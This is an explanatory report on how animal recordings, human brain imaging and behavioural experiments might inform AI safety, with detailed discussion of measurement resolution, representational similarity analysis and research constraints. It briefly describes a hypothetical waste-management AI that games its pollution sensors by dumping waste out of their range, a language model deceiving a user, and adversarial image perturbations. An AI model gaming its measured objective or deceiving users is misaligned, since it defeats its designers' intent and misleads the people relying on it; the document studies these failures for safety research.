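# Animal recordings, human brain imaging and behavioural experiments as evidence for AI safety

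## Three kinds of evidence and the safety questions put to them

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems helpful to people and not harmful. It has mostly developed separately from neuroscience, the study of brains and nervous systems, although neuroscience has given AI some of its central ideas. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) recounts how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's description of repeating feature detectors in the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, a widely used design for image recognition. The attention operation in today's language models resembles the way people attend to something without moving their eyes. Ideas like these made AI systems more capable, and some neuroscientists now propose that evidence about brains and minds could also make them safer.

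How plausible that is depends a good deal on the kind of evidence. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) give the fullest survey in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of over a hundred pages posted in November 2024 and revised in April 2025. They define neuroscience broadly, as three kinds of work: high-resolution neurophysiology in animals, non-invasive measurements of human brains, and behavioural cognitive science with no brain measurement. They assess eight families of proposals and try to state the tasks, recording capabilities, brain areas, animal models and scale of data each would need. Many of the proposals had existed only in white papers, blog posts and short talks, so this was often the first attempt to specify them in detail. The roadmap's estimates of what is feasible deserve some caution, because it is partly addressed to funders, its lead authors work at a foundation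 that funds neuroscience, and it recommends large investments in the field.

### One experiment of each kind

High-resolution neurophysiology means recording the activity of individual neurons with electrodes or a microscope. In a typical experiment, researchers show mice thousands of photographs of natural scenes while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process visual input. They also track where each mouse is looking and how wide its pupils are. They then train a neural network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph. If the network predicts well, it can serve as a sensory digital twin, which researchers can experiment on in place of the real neurons, using images the mice never saw.

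The two main human measurements are electroencephalography (EEG) and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). EEG records voltage on the scalp and is precise in time but coarse in space. fMRI tracks blood oxygen, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity, in small volumes called voxels. Mineault and colleagues describe an experiment in which Moussa and colleagues used fMRI recordings of people listening to natural stories to adjust three families of speech model, bringing the models' internal activity closer to the listeners' brain activity. This procedure is called brain-tuning. The recordings provided the supervision, and the listeners were not asked to judge or label anything.

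Behavioural cognitive science uses people's choices, judgements, errors, response times and eye movements as evidence. In a common design, a person sees three pictures and decides which two are most alike. One answer carries little information, but from many answers researchers can reconstruct how people group things (a chihuahua belongs nearer to a wolf than to a muffin, for example) and then train an image model to group things in the same way. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* called for safety research to include experiments on people in 2019, before the roadmap, especially for tasks that machine learning could not yet do.

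The three kinds of evidence overlap somewhat. Some laboratories record single neurons in people with epilepsy, and almost every brain recording comes with some behavioural data. But the grouping reflects the differences that matter in practice, which are what a researcher can observe, in whom, and for how much money.

### Robustness, specification and assurance

Mineault and colleagues sort the safety questions under three aims from a framework that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2018. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides the field in the same way.

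**Robustness** is acceptable behaviour on inputs that are unexpected or chosen to cause errors. In a column for The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Mineault gives the example of an image classifier that correctly labels a photograph of his dog as a chihuahua. When targeted noise too faint for a person to notice is added, the classifier confidently labels the dog a microwave. Robustness can also fail without malicious intent. A self-driving car might meet a child running into the road in a snowstorm just as a traffic light malfunctions, a combination that no collection of training data is likely to contain. Researchers call this an out-of-distribution input, one that differs markedly from those a system was trained on. Robustness also includes recognising uncertainty, so that a system can slow down or ask for help.

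**Specification** is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, imagine an autonomous waste-management system with the goal "reduce pollution". The system dumps the waste in a neighbouring region, outside the range of its sensors, so its readings show less pollution. Its designers intended a further condition but didn't write it down, because any person would have taken it for granted.

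**Assurance** is checking that a system works as intended, including by looking inside it. A language model may give a false answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge, is repeating a mistake from its training text, or is deceiving the user. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the answer is the same in all three cases, so testers who see only outputs can't tell which remedy is needed. They can also test only for problems they have thought of.

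Some failures fit more than one heading. Image classifiers often mistake a cow on a beach for a camel because they have learned to rely on the background. Mineault and colleagues count such shortcuts as failures of specification (the classifier learned a different task from the intended one), but the error appears only on unusual photographs, so it also looks like a failure of robustness. They use a separate label, "simulation", for proposals to reproduce a whole brain or mind, reasoning that a successful copy would have all the safety-relevant properties of the original.

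### The basic tools

A handful of technical ideas recur in nearly all of this work.

A *loss function* puts a number on how wrong a model's outputs are, and training means adjusting the model's internal weights to make that number smaller. If the right answers are y₁ to yₙ and the model gives ŷ₁ to ŷₙ, a standard choice is the mean squared error:

L = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens to an agent when it acts, and the agent learns to act in ways that produce a high total reward over time. The waste system's reward was, in effect, the negative of the pollution measured at its sensors. The specification problem is the gap between that quantity and what the designers wanted. Mineault and colleagues consider loss functions attractive to copy from brains because they define a goal without reference to neurons or silicon.

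An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly to people, so that a model gets it wrong. For an image x and a classifier f, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with no pixel changed by more than a small amount ε.

The definition of an adversarial example depends on human perception. If a classifier labels an altered picture of a dog as a microwave, that is a mistake only because a human observer still sees a dog. Mineault and colleagues therefore argue that the solution may lie in studying human perception, and potentially that of primates and rodents. The inference is natural enough for humans, but extending it to mice requires assuming that mouse and human vision are robust for similar reasons.

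An *encoding model* predicts neural responses from a stimulus, or from an AI model's internal activity in response to that stimulus. In the simplest version the predicted response of a neuron (or a voxel) is a weighted sum of features:

r̂(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is a list of numbers describing the stimulus, and w contains that neuron's weights. Researchers fit w on some of the stimuli and test the predictions on others. The mouse digital twin is a large encoding model in which a single network, called the core, learns φ for all the neurons at once.

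*Representational similarity analysis* compares two systems by which pairs of stimuli produce similar responses in each. A set of 100 pictures forms 4,950 pairs, and researchers can measure how different the responses to each pair are in a mouse's V1, in a person's fMRI scan, or in one layer of an AI model. This gives a list of 4,950 numbers for each system, and the comparison is the correlation between two such lists. The method doesn't require matching neurons to artificial units, and it can also include people's own similarity judgements. A high correlation doesn't show that two systems share a mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce similar responses to the same pairs.

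### Marr's levels

Mineault and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation for information-processing systems to describe what each kind of evidence can reveal. The *computational* level is the problem the system solves, the *algorithmic* level is the procedure it follows and the way it represents information, and the *implementation* level is the physical machinery. For instance, a shop till adds up prices (computational) digit by digit, carrying where necessary (algorithmic), using cogs or transistors (implementation). Someone who only watches customers pay can work out that the till adds. They would need to time it or observe its mistakes to find out how it carries, and open it to find out whether it uses cogs or transistors.

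Mineault and colleagues assign proposals to these levels, and the kinds of evidence line up roughly as follows.

| Kind of evidence | Level it reaches most directly | What it also constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural experiments | Computational: what people achieve and what they trade off | The algorithm, through errors and response times |
| EEG and fMRI | Algorithmic: which stimuli the brain treats as alike, and in what order processing happens | The implementation only coarsely, by region |
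| Recordings of individual neurons | Algorithmic, in much finer detail | Part of the implementation |

Recordings of individual neurons are not enough for a model at the implementation level, because a digital twin can reproduce what neurons respond to without reproducing how they are wired together. Mineault and colleagues therefore place sensory digital twins at the algorithmic level and reserve the implementation level mostly for detailed physical simulations, which also need a map of the connections between neurons.

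They do not think any one level is enough. Simulating everything from the physics up is probably many years away and would waste a great deal of computing power. Working only at the higher levels could leave out a detail that produces the robustness. Nobody can say in advance which details matter, so they recommend working on all the levels together. This is a sensible hedge against not knowing where safety-relevant properties come from, but it takes a lot of resources.

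### The general argument

Behind most of the proposals is an argument with four steps:

1. People and other animals have some properties that would make AI systems safer.
2. Those properties depend on identifiable features of brains or minds.
3. Experiments can measure those features.
4. Engineers can build the features into AI systems, and the safety comes with them.

A proposal needs all four to hold for the property it targets, and the evidence is much better for some properties than for others.

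It is easiest to show that people have something worth copying in perception. Mammals, birds and cephalopods cope well with situations unlike any they have met before. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop in August 2025, reports that current models, including those built for reasoning, are still fragile under minor perturbations that do not trouble humans. The case is harder to make for cooperation and good values. Mineault and colleagues rightly point out that humans organise themselves into societies that encourage prosocial conduct, but human values have only ever had to work under human conditions. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai suspects that human values have their own adversarial examples, and that AI systems could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. Dai argues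 by analogy with machine learning and presents this as a reasonable expectation rather than a finding. Even so, it makes good human behaviour a weaker premise than good human perception.

Researchers also disagree about whether good conduct resides in brains at all. Mineault and colleagues write that humans' social capacities emerge "in part" from the architecture of the brain, and it matters a lot how large that part is. *Alignment is social*, a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, observe that the social norms and institutions that apply to people do not constrain AI agents. If most of what keeps a person honest is reputation, law and the company of other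 people, then an AI system that had a faithful copy of the social brain but none of those surroundings might not stay honest for long.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes nearly the opposite view. *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety* summarises his account, in which the cortex mostly learns from scratch and evolved circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem ultimately ground all human motivations, including prosocial ones. If he is right, researchers have a fairly compact set of circuits to look for, but it is unclear how much finding them would help with AI safety. In the discussion of *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one side argued that since people already plan to rely on trusted humans to oversee AI, somebody should find out why those humans deserve the trust. The other side replied that nobody proposes children or chimpanzees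 as overseers, and that evolved and early-learned behaviour is far from the hard part of human alignment. Both points seem partly right, since inborn drives may be necessary for adult trustworthiness but far from sufficient.

Noise and incomplete coverage limit measurement, but better instruments would reduce both. A harder problem is identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data could single out one explanation among its rivals. Mineault and colleagues conclude that present methods of comparing AI models with brains do not single out the loss functions that brains use.

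Transfer can go wrong in two ways. First, a system may copy human behaviour only superficially, using shortcuts, and then fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. This is the main reason Mineault and colleagues want evidence about the process behind a decision as well as the decision itself. Second, the transfer may succeed but mostly make the system more capable. Mineault and colleagues prefer approaches that improve safety without drastically increasing capability, and they concede that the field still lacks a theory of when brain-inspired methods make a system safer.

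### Grounding values in neuropsychology

Sarma and colleagues had put forward a version of this argument for human values in 2018. They recommended two lines of research in parallel. One was to simulate the nervous systems of simple animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans* with its 302 neurons. The other was to ground the goals of AI systems in neuropsychology, by which they meant any research that relates psychological functions to the underlying neural architecture. They suggested that human values might have three components:

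- reward systems common to all mammals, which affective neuroscience lists as play, panic/grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care;
- specifically human elaborations of these, such as group affiliation, storytelling and gift-giving;
- the products of human deliberation and of several millennia of social and cultural evolution.

They hoped that a system starting with a good prior, a well-informed initial guess about what people value, would need fewer examples to learn the rest and so have fewer chances to do damage while learning.

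Each component calls for different evidence. Animal recordings can provide evidence about the reward systems that all mammals have, but they reveal little about gift-giving. To understand the products of culture, researchers have to study people and what they say, do and write. Sarma and colleagues proposed a research agenda and reported no experiments. They considered the widespread doubt about whether results in biology and psychology replicate a serious obstacle, and thought the most immediate next step was a community effort to repeat the key studies. If an AI system based its initial model of human values on findings that later failed to replicate, it would start with a confident but mistaken prior, which could be worse than a vague one.

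### The objection that humans are not safe

An obvious objection is that humans are a poor model of safety. They wage war, deceive one another, and favour their own family, party and race, and their mental shortcuts leave them open to manipulation. Mineault and colleagues raise most of these points. They add that copying an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, would not solve the problem, because even identical twins can lead very different lives, and a copy that is slightly wrong or meets different circumstances may behave in ways the original never did.

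Their answer is that researchers should isolate particular good properties, such as robust perception, cooperation and the ability to work out what others are thinking, and reproduce only those.

This works only to the extent that the good properties can be separated from the bad ones. In perception they plausibly can be. Recognising a chihuahua through noise does not seem to require aggression or tribal loyalty, so a vision model trained on mouse recordings is unlikely to acquire either. Separation is harder for motivation. Rage appears in the same list of mammalian reward systems as care, and the group loyalty that lets people cooperate with insiders may be hard to separate from their hostility to outsiders. The ability to work out what others are thinking is useful both for helping people and for deceiving them. Byrnes's plan for social instincts is to reverse-engineer them, make some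 edits and install the result, but nobody yet understands the circuits well enough to make those edits.

Choosing which features of the brain to copy is also easier at some of Marr's levels than at others. Researchers can pick out a particular loss function or way of representing images, but a simulation of an entire human brain would include the dangerous parts too, and they would have to find those afterwards and switch them off. Mineault and colleagues suggest that tools for looking inside artificial networks might one day make that possible, though they call the idea speculative.

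## What each method measures: resolution, coverage and noise

The "resolution" of a brain recording can refer to four different properties. *Spatial detail* is the size of the smallest patch of tissue that a method can distinguish from its neighbours. *Temporal detail* is how precisely it times events. *Coverage* is the share of a nervous system's neurons that it records at once. *Signal-to-noise ratio* is the size of the response being studied relative to all other variation in the measurement. No current method does well on all four, mostly because each measures a different physical trace of neural activity.

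Repeating a measurement can improve its signal-to-noise ratio. If the noise is independent across trials, averaging n trials divides it by √n, so halving the noise takes four times as many trials. The other three properties depend on the instrument and the biology, and more trials do little to improve them.

### Electrodes and microscopes

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a voltage change across its membrane that lasts about a thousandth of a second. Current flows into the active parts of the membrane and out of the inactive parts, which slightly changes the voltage in the surrounding fluid. An electrode measures the sum of these changes near its tip. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) separates this sum into three components. Spikes that researchers can assign to one neuron come from cells right next to the tip. A blend of spikes from a small population comes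 from within 100 to 300 micrometres. The slow part, called the local field potential, reflects activity around the synapses (the junctions where neurons receive input) up to 3 millimetres away.

Neuropixels probes are thin silicon needles with about a thousand recording sites, and they amplify and digitise the signal on the probe itself. *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes* (Steinmetz, Koch and colleagues, 2018) credits them with low-noise recordings from hundreds of neurons. Software then sorts the spikes by cell, using their shape and the sites where they appear. Temporal resolution is hardly a constraint. In the macaque experiments of *Live Spike Sorting of Large-scale Neural Recordings*, the probe sampled the spike signal 30,000 times a second, or about 30 times during a single spike. The noise specified for the Neuropixels 2.0 probe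 is 6.8 microvolts, which is lower than the tens to hundreds of microvolts that spikes from a nearby neuron typically measure.

Neuropixels probes record only a small fraction of the brain's neurons. A standard probe records from 384 of its sites at a time, and so does the macaque version in *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, which has 4,416 sites along a 45-millimetre shank. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) raised the number of sites recorded at once to 1,536 and put two of the new probes into each mouse. Over 40 sessions in six mice, they averaged 1,139 well-isolated neurons per session, against about 285 when they discarded channels to imitate the standard probe. But *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* reports about five million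 neurons in one hemisphere of mouse cortex. Even if all 1,139 neurons had been cortical, they would be roughly one in 9,000 of those in the two hemispheres.

Pooling sessions doesn't fully make up for this, because separate sessions can't reveal a relationship between two neurons that were never recorded together. Chang and colleagues looked for pairs of neurons in which one neuron's activity helped predict the other's later activity. They found more such pairs in one session with both full probes than in four simulated sessions with smaller probes, although the total number of channels was the same.

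Calcium imaging records neurons with a microscope instead of an electrode. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, and researchers can make neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium binds to it. They usually use a two-photon microscope, which scans the tissue with a laser and measures each cell's glow. The glow takes some tenths of a second to fade, so when spikes follow each other quickly, their signals merge. Chang and colleagues note that the method covers the upper surface of the cortex well but is poorly suited to deeper structures.

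The coverage of two-photon imaging depends greatly on the animal. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016) write in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* that it can capture a large proportion of the neurons in certain small animals, whereas electrodes reach an "almost vanishingly small subset". In mice the share is still low. One of the largest digital twins that Mineault and colleagues describe used about 66,000 neurons from eight mice, or about 8,000 per mouse. Mouse V1 has about 476,000 neurons in each hemisphere, so even if all 8,000 had been in one hemisphere's V1 and recorded together, they would have been less than 2 per cent of its neurons.

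### Blood oxygen and the contents of a voxel

fMRI measures neural activity less directly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active tissue uses more oxygen, and the local blood supply increases to deliver it. *Autism spectrum disorder, functional MRI and MR spectroscopy* explains that oxygen-rich areas give a stronger signal in the scanner because the magnetic properties of blood depend on its oxygen content. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. The blood response takes several seconds to rise and fall, and a scan of the whole brain usually takes a second or two.

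The BOLD signal also tracks something different from what electrodes record. Logothetis and co-workers measured blood oxygen and electrical activity at the same time in the visual cortex of monkeys. Field potentials predicted the BOLD signal somewhat better than spikes did. More tellingly, the blood response remained at full strength in cases where spiking had stopped but field potentials still varied with the stimulus. Logothetis concludes that BOLD mainly reflects a region's input and local processing, and only loosely the spikes it sends elsewhere. Researchers can't easily use the signal to distinguish between excitation and inhibition, between input from the eyes and feedback from higher areas, or between processing of the stimulus and a general change in arousal. Logothetis thinks better scanners won't solve these problems, because the problems come from how the brain's circuits work.

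The number of neurons that one voxel averages over depends on the size of the voxel and on how densely neurons are packed. Mineault and colleagues put it at tens of thousands in one passage and hundreds of thousands in another. *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success* gives a typical voxel as 2 to 4 millimetres on each side and a density of roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of grey matter. A direct count suggests a lower density. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) mapped a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex under an electron microscope and found about 57,000 cells. Glia (supporting cells) outnumbered neurons two to one, so at most 19,000 of the cells were neurons.

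At 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a round figure consistent with that count, a voxel 1 millimetre on each side holds 16,000 neurons, a 2-millimetre voxel about 130,000 and a 3-millimetre voxel about 430,000. At the older density of 50,000, the 2-millimetre voxel would hold 400,000 and the 3-millimetre voxel 1.35 million. An ordinary voxel full of grey matter therefore holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, and only voxels of about a cubic millimetre hold tens of thousands. The direct count is limited because it comes from one piece of tissue, which surgeons removed to reach an epileptic focus. Density also varies a lot between areas. *Cell Densities in the Mouse Brain*, a systematic review, reports estimates from 48,000 per cubic millimetre in one part of mouse cortex to 155,000 in visual cortex. Many real voxels also contain some white matter or fluid, which lowers the number of neurons.

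Voxels are getting smaller, but columns of neurons with similar preferences are only 200 to 500 micrometres wide. *Voxel-Matching NORDIC*, which presents a noise-reduction method, cites a requirement of about half a millimetre per side to resolve columns and layers. A voxel that size would still contain around 2,000 neurons, and its signal is weaker relative to the noise because it contains less tissue. Logothetis argues that in a system as large as the human cortex, with some ten billion neurons, it is probably more useful to know how groups of similar neurons work together than to record single neurons. He thinks voxels a little under a millimetre wide might be ideal for most questions. That is reasonable for studying how brain regions cooperate, but less helpful for copying the neural code that makes vision robust.

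### Voltage on the scalp, and behaviour

EEG measures voltage, as an electrode inside the brain does, but from several centimetres away and through the skull. One neuron's contribution is far too small to detect from there. EEG picks up a signal only when many thousands of neurons that point in the same direction receive input at about the same time, so that their currents add up. The voltage reaches the scalp with practically no delay, so EEG can time events to within milliseconds.

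The cost is in space. If s lists the activity of every patch of cortex and A describes how strongly each patch affects each electrode, the voltages are

v = A · s + noise

With 64 electrodes and thousands of patches, infinitely many activity patterns s produce the same electrode readings v. Researchers have to add assumptions to choose one, for example that activity is smooth or confined to a few places. *Effects of Spatial Pattern Scale of Brain Activity* contrasts this with fMRI, where locating the source of the signal is well-posed, meaning that the data determine the answer. The signal-to-noise ratio is also poor. If a picture evokes a response of 5 microvolts against background noise of 20, a researcher has to average 100 repeats to reduce the noise to 2 microvolts.

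Behavioural measures are the least direct of the three methods. A key press yields a choice and a response time, and both depend on everything that happens between the eye and the hand. Timing equipment can be accurate to a few milliseconds, but the response time combines perception, decision and movement, and researchers need a model or a comparison between conditions to separate them. The noise also differs in kind, because people get bored, guess and change strategy. Averaging over trials hides a change of strategy without removing it.

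The table compares the five methods. Its entries for EEG, behaviour and the size of fMRI responses are orders of magnitude, and they vary with the equipment and the task.

| Method | Spatial detail | Temporal detail | Coverage at once | Signal and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropixels electrodes | Single neurons close to the probe | Under a millisecond | About 1,100 neurons with two of the newest probes, or 0.01% of a mouse's cortex at most | Noise of about 7 microvolts against spikes of tens to hundreds |
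| Two-photon calcium imaging | Single neurons, mostly near the surface | Tenths of a second | Thousands of neurons in a mouse, and a large share of the brain in some very small animals | Clear for busy neurons, but isolated spikes are easy to miss |
| fMRI | Usually 2–4 mm, about 0.5 mm at the frontier | Seconds | Nearly the whole brain, but only as averages | Responses of around 1% of the signal, so many repeats |
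| EEG | Centimetres | Milliseconds | Broad areas of cortex, added together | A few microvolts against tens, so dozens of repeats or more |
| Behaviour | None | Milliseconds, but one total per decision | No neurons directly | Lapses, guesses and changes of strategy |

### One misnamed photograph

Suppose a subject glimpses a photograph of a dog that someone has slightly altered, and calls it a cat. (An animal would answer by choosing one of two targets that it had learned to associate with dogs and cats.)

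The behavioural record would contain the word "cat", the response time and perhaps where the subject looked. A slow answer might suggest hesitation. The record would not show whether the subject's visual system represented the dog as a cat, or whether it represented the dog correctly and the mistake arose later, when the subject chose a word or a target.

Electrodes in a visual area could answer part of that question. Researchers would record responses to ordinary photographs of dogs and cats, train a classifier to tell the two apart by the spikes, and then apply it to the altered photograph from moment to moment. Chang and colleagues used a similar approach with mice that licked a water port as it moved through seven positions. On some trials, the port unexpectedly moved backwards. Classifiers working in steps of 2.5 milliseconds were trained to tell these trials from the others. The difference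 was detectable first in the tongue and jaw part of the motor cortex, then in a neighbouring motor area, and later in the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. With the altered photograph, the method could show when activity began to resemble the response to a cat, and in which recorded area this happened first. If the mistake began in an area without a probe, the recording would show only its later effects.

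A researcher using calcium imaging could identify which of several thousand neighbouring neurons responded differently to the altered picture. The recording would lose most of the information about the order in which they responded, because a subject can recognise a picture and start to answer before the glow from the first spikes has faded.

fMRI would cover every area at once. It might show a dog-like pattern in early visual cortex and a cat-like one further along, which would be a clue to where the error arose. But the whole episode would fit inside one or two scans, so if the early visual areas responded differently, researchers couldn't tell from the BOLD signal alone whether the alteration had changed their response directly or the mistaken interpretation had fed back to them. A large change in a few neurons could also look the same as a small change in many.

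EEG would show when responses to the original and altered photographs diverged, which would help separate an early perceptual error from a late one. Because the signal is noisy, researchers would have to show the pictures many times and average the responses, and the subject might name the altered photograph correctly most of the time. The average might then differ from the response on the one occasion when the subject said "cat".

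### What survives averaging

fMRI studies routinely distinguish responses to different pictures, even though each voxel blends the activity of a hundred thousand neurons. Part of the explanation is a mathematical result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

Take two pictures, and let dᵢ be the difference between neuron i's responses to them. The true squared distance between the two responses is Σ dᵢ². A voxel weights each neuron by some amount wᵢ, so the voxel's own difference is Σ wᵢdᵢ. If the weights are random and independent, with a mean of zero and variance σ², the expected square of the voxel's difference is

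E[(Σ wᵢdᵢ)²] = σ² · Σ dᵢ²

Squaring the sum produces products of different neurons' weights, but these are positive as often as negative, so they cancel out on average and leave the true squared distance multiplied by a constant. The estimate from a single voxel is very rough, but combining many voxels gives a good one.

The lemma gives the number of measurements that is enough. In the version that *Simple Analysis of Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform under Neuroscience Constraints* (2020) states, for any n points there is a way of mixing the original dimensions into d new ones that changes every distance by at most a fraction ε, where

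d = O(ε⁻² · log n)

The O means "at most proportional to". The number of neurons doesn't appear in the formula. Going from 100 pictures to 10,000 only doubles the number of measurements needed, although halving the permitted error quadruples that number. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen apply this to fMRI, arguing that if voxels mixed neurons at random, enough voxels would give nearly the same table of distances between pictures as the neurons themselves, and representational similarity analysis needs only that table.

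Even perfectly preserved distances between responses don't show how each neuron responds. For example, suppose two brains each have two neurons that respond to the same two pictures. In one brain, each neuron responds to only one picture, so the pictures produce the responses (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the other, both neurons respond to both pictures, producing (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), where a negative number means firing below the usual rate. The distance between the pictures is 1.41 in both brains, so it can't be used to tell the two arrangements apart. Rotating the responses of any number of neurons also leaves the distances unchanged.

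The lemma also applies to electrode recordings. *Random projections of random manifolds* (2016) suggests treating a recording of some neurons out of many as a random projection. This works when the difference between the responses to two pictures is spread over many neurons. If only ten neurons in a population of 100,000 distinguish the pictures, a random sample of 1,000 will miss all ten about nine times out of ten. The number of neurons researchers need to record therefore depends heavily on whether a slight alteration to a photograph changes the responses of many neurons a little or a few neurons a lot.

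### Do voxels mix neurons at random?

The argument for fMRI depends on the assumption that a neuron's weight in a voxel is unrelated to what the neuron responds to. There are several reasons to doubt this.

A voxel's signal averages the activity of its neurons, so every neuron has a positive weight and the weights can't have a mean of zero. If their mean is μ, the expected squared difference between a voxel's responses to two pictures gains an extra term, μ²(Σ dᵢ)², where dᵢ is the difference in neuron i's activity. This term exaggerates the distance between pictures that differ in the total activity they cause. It is the same in every voxel, so researchers can remove it by subtracting the average across voxels.

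The layout of the cortex is a more serious problem. Neighbouring neurons in V1 respond to the same part of the visual field, but nearby groups can prefer different edge orientations, such as horizontal or vertical. Voxels therefore thoroughly mix responses to different orientations but keep locations separate. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen construct a worst case with small discs that contain a horizontal or vertical bar in the left half, the right half or both. A simplified calculation of the effect uses four groups of V1 neurons: left-horizontal, left-vertical, right-horizontal and right-vertical.

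- Two horizontal bars produce (1, 0, 1, 0).
- Two vertical bars produce (0, 1, 0, 1).
- A single horizontal bar on the left produces (1, 0, 0, 0).

In the neurons' responses, the two horizontal bars are a distance of 2 from the two vertical bars and only 1 from the single bar. If one voxel adds up both left-hand groups and another adds up both right-hand groups, the single bar gives (1, 0), while two horizontal bars and two vertical bars both give (1, 1), so the pair that was furthest apart is now identical. Real voxels don't sample orientations quite evenly, so some of the information remains, but for these stimuli Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen expect the distances in voxels to be negatively correlated with the distances in neurons.

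They also tested the assumption with ordinary photographs, using an artificial network in place of a brain so that they would know the right answer. Each of the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, stood in for a brain region. They showed the network 92 photographs of objects and simulated scans of 12 subjects, averaging neighbouring units to make 500 voxels and adding a lot of noise. Then they tested which layer best matched the simulated scans. Standard representational similarity analysis picked the correct layer in three cases out of five. Changing how widely the voxels averaged often altered the distances more than switching to a different layer.

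The lemma held in part, since fresh sets of 500 voxels from the same layer gave almost identical distances. The analysis was misled because local averaging had distorted the distances in the same way every time, which adding more voxels can't correct. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen's remedy is to simulate the averaging too. When they passed each candidate layer through a model of the scanner before comparing it with the data, they could identify the right layer in every case, without knowing how widely the voxels averaged. This is encouraging, but the test was favourable because the correct answer was among the five candidates and the model of the scanner had the same form as the process that generated the data. Neither is guaranteed with a real brain.

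The lemma does not account for noise. If 100,000 neurons with unrelated preferences were mixed at random, their differences would mostly cancel, and the average would change by only about 1/√100,000, or 0.3 per cent, of a typical single neuron's change. The distances would be preserved in principle but almost impossible to measure. fMRI works as well as it does partly because similar neurons cluster together, but this clustering also violates the assumption of random mixing.

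An fMRI scan is most reliable for distinctions that vary slowly across the cortex and least reliable for features that change over a fraction of a millimetre. Object categories may be among the slowly varying distinctions, since some studies have found strikingly similar distances with fMRI and single-neuron recordings. Mineault and colleagues similarly suggest that animal recordings can capture the "micro-geometry" of image recognition, while non-invasive human data capture the "macro-geometry". Because adversarial alterations are so small, the robustness that researchers hope to copy could well depend on fine-scale activity, but fMRI alone cannot confirm this.

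### Methods that fall between the three kinds

The grouping into animal neurophysiology, non-invasive human measurement and behaviour sorts methods by both what they measure and whom they measure. Some methods do not fit these combinations.

Recordings from electrodes implanted in people with epilepsy, some of them now Neuropixels probes, resemble animal recordings on all four properties because the physics is the same. Unlike an animal, though, a human subject can give a verbal answer, such as "cat", and explain it. Doctors decide where the electrodes go on medical grounds, so coverage is small and outside the researcher's control.

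Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same currents produce outside the head. The skull distorts magnetic fields less than it distorts voltages, so MEG usually locates activity somewhat better than EEG. But there are still far more possible sources than sensors, so locating activity requires the same kind of extra assumptions as with EEG.

Functional ultrasound uses sound waves to measure changes in blood volume, so, like fMRI, it relies on the uncertain link between blood changes and neural activity. Its voxels are far smaller, though. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades*, a study of a brain area involved in eye movements, estimates that each of its voxels contains about 65 neurons, against 16,000 to 24,000 in an fMRI voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres. Its spatial detail is therefore much closer to that of electrodes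 than to that of ordinary fMRI, though somewhat lower than the figure of 65 suggests, because neighbouring voxels share blood vessels and their signals partly duplicate one another. In people, it may also require a way past the skull, so it isn't always non-invasive.

Eye tracking is a behavioural measure, but it continuously records what subjects look at while they are still deciding. Human vision is much sharper at the centre of gaze than in the periphery, so a fixation on the dog's ears is reasonable evidence that the ears influenced the answer. It isn't proof, because people can attend to something without looking at it. The same camera measures the pupil, which widens with arousal as well as in dim light. During a brain scan, pupil size gives researchers some independent evidence about arousal, one of the influences that the BOLD signal can't separate from the processing of the picture.

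## Who can be studied, on what tasks and at what cost

A recording method helps with a safety question only if researchers can use it on a suitable subject doing a suitable task. Five constraints determine whether they can: which species or people are available, which tasks they can do, how long a session lasts, what interventions the rules permit, and what an hour of data costs. Relaxing one constraint usually tightens another. For example, researchers can put electrodes in a monkey's visual cortex, but the monkey can't read a question. An online participant can read and answer one within four minutes for about a dollar, but without any recording of their brain activity.

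### Subjects and their tasks

The simplest animal experiments need no training, because the animal only has to look or listen. If the animal has to give an answer, researchers must first teach it a rule through rewards, which typically takes weeks with mice and months with monkeys. They also have to check that it learned the rule they intended. A mouse that seems to tell dogs from cats may only be telling dark pictures from bright ones, much as an image classifier may rely on the background.

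Animals can't be trained to follow written instructions, explain a choice or consider a moral dilemma. They do explore, cooperate and compete, but those behaviours are hard to study with current equipment. An animal with its head fixed under a microscope can't explore a new place or approach another animal normally. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a review of efforts to reproduce brains in software, finds that large-scale recordings from freely moving animals are still scarce.

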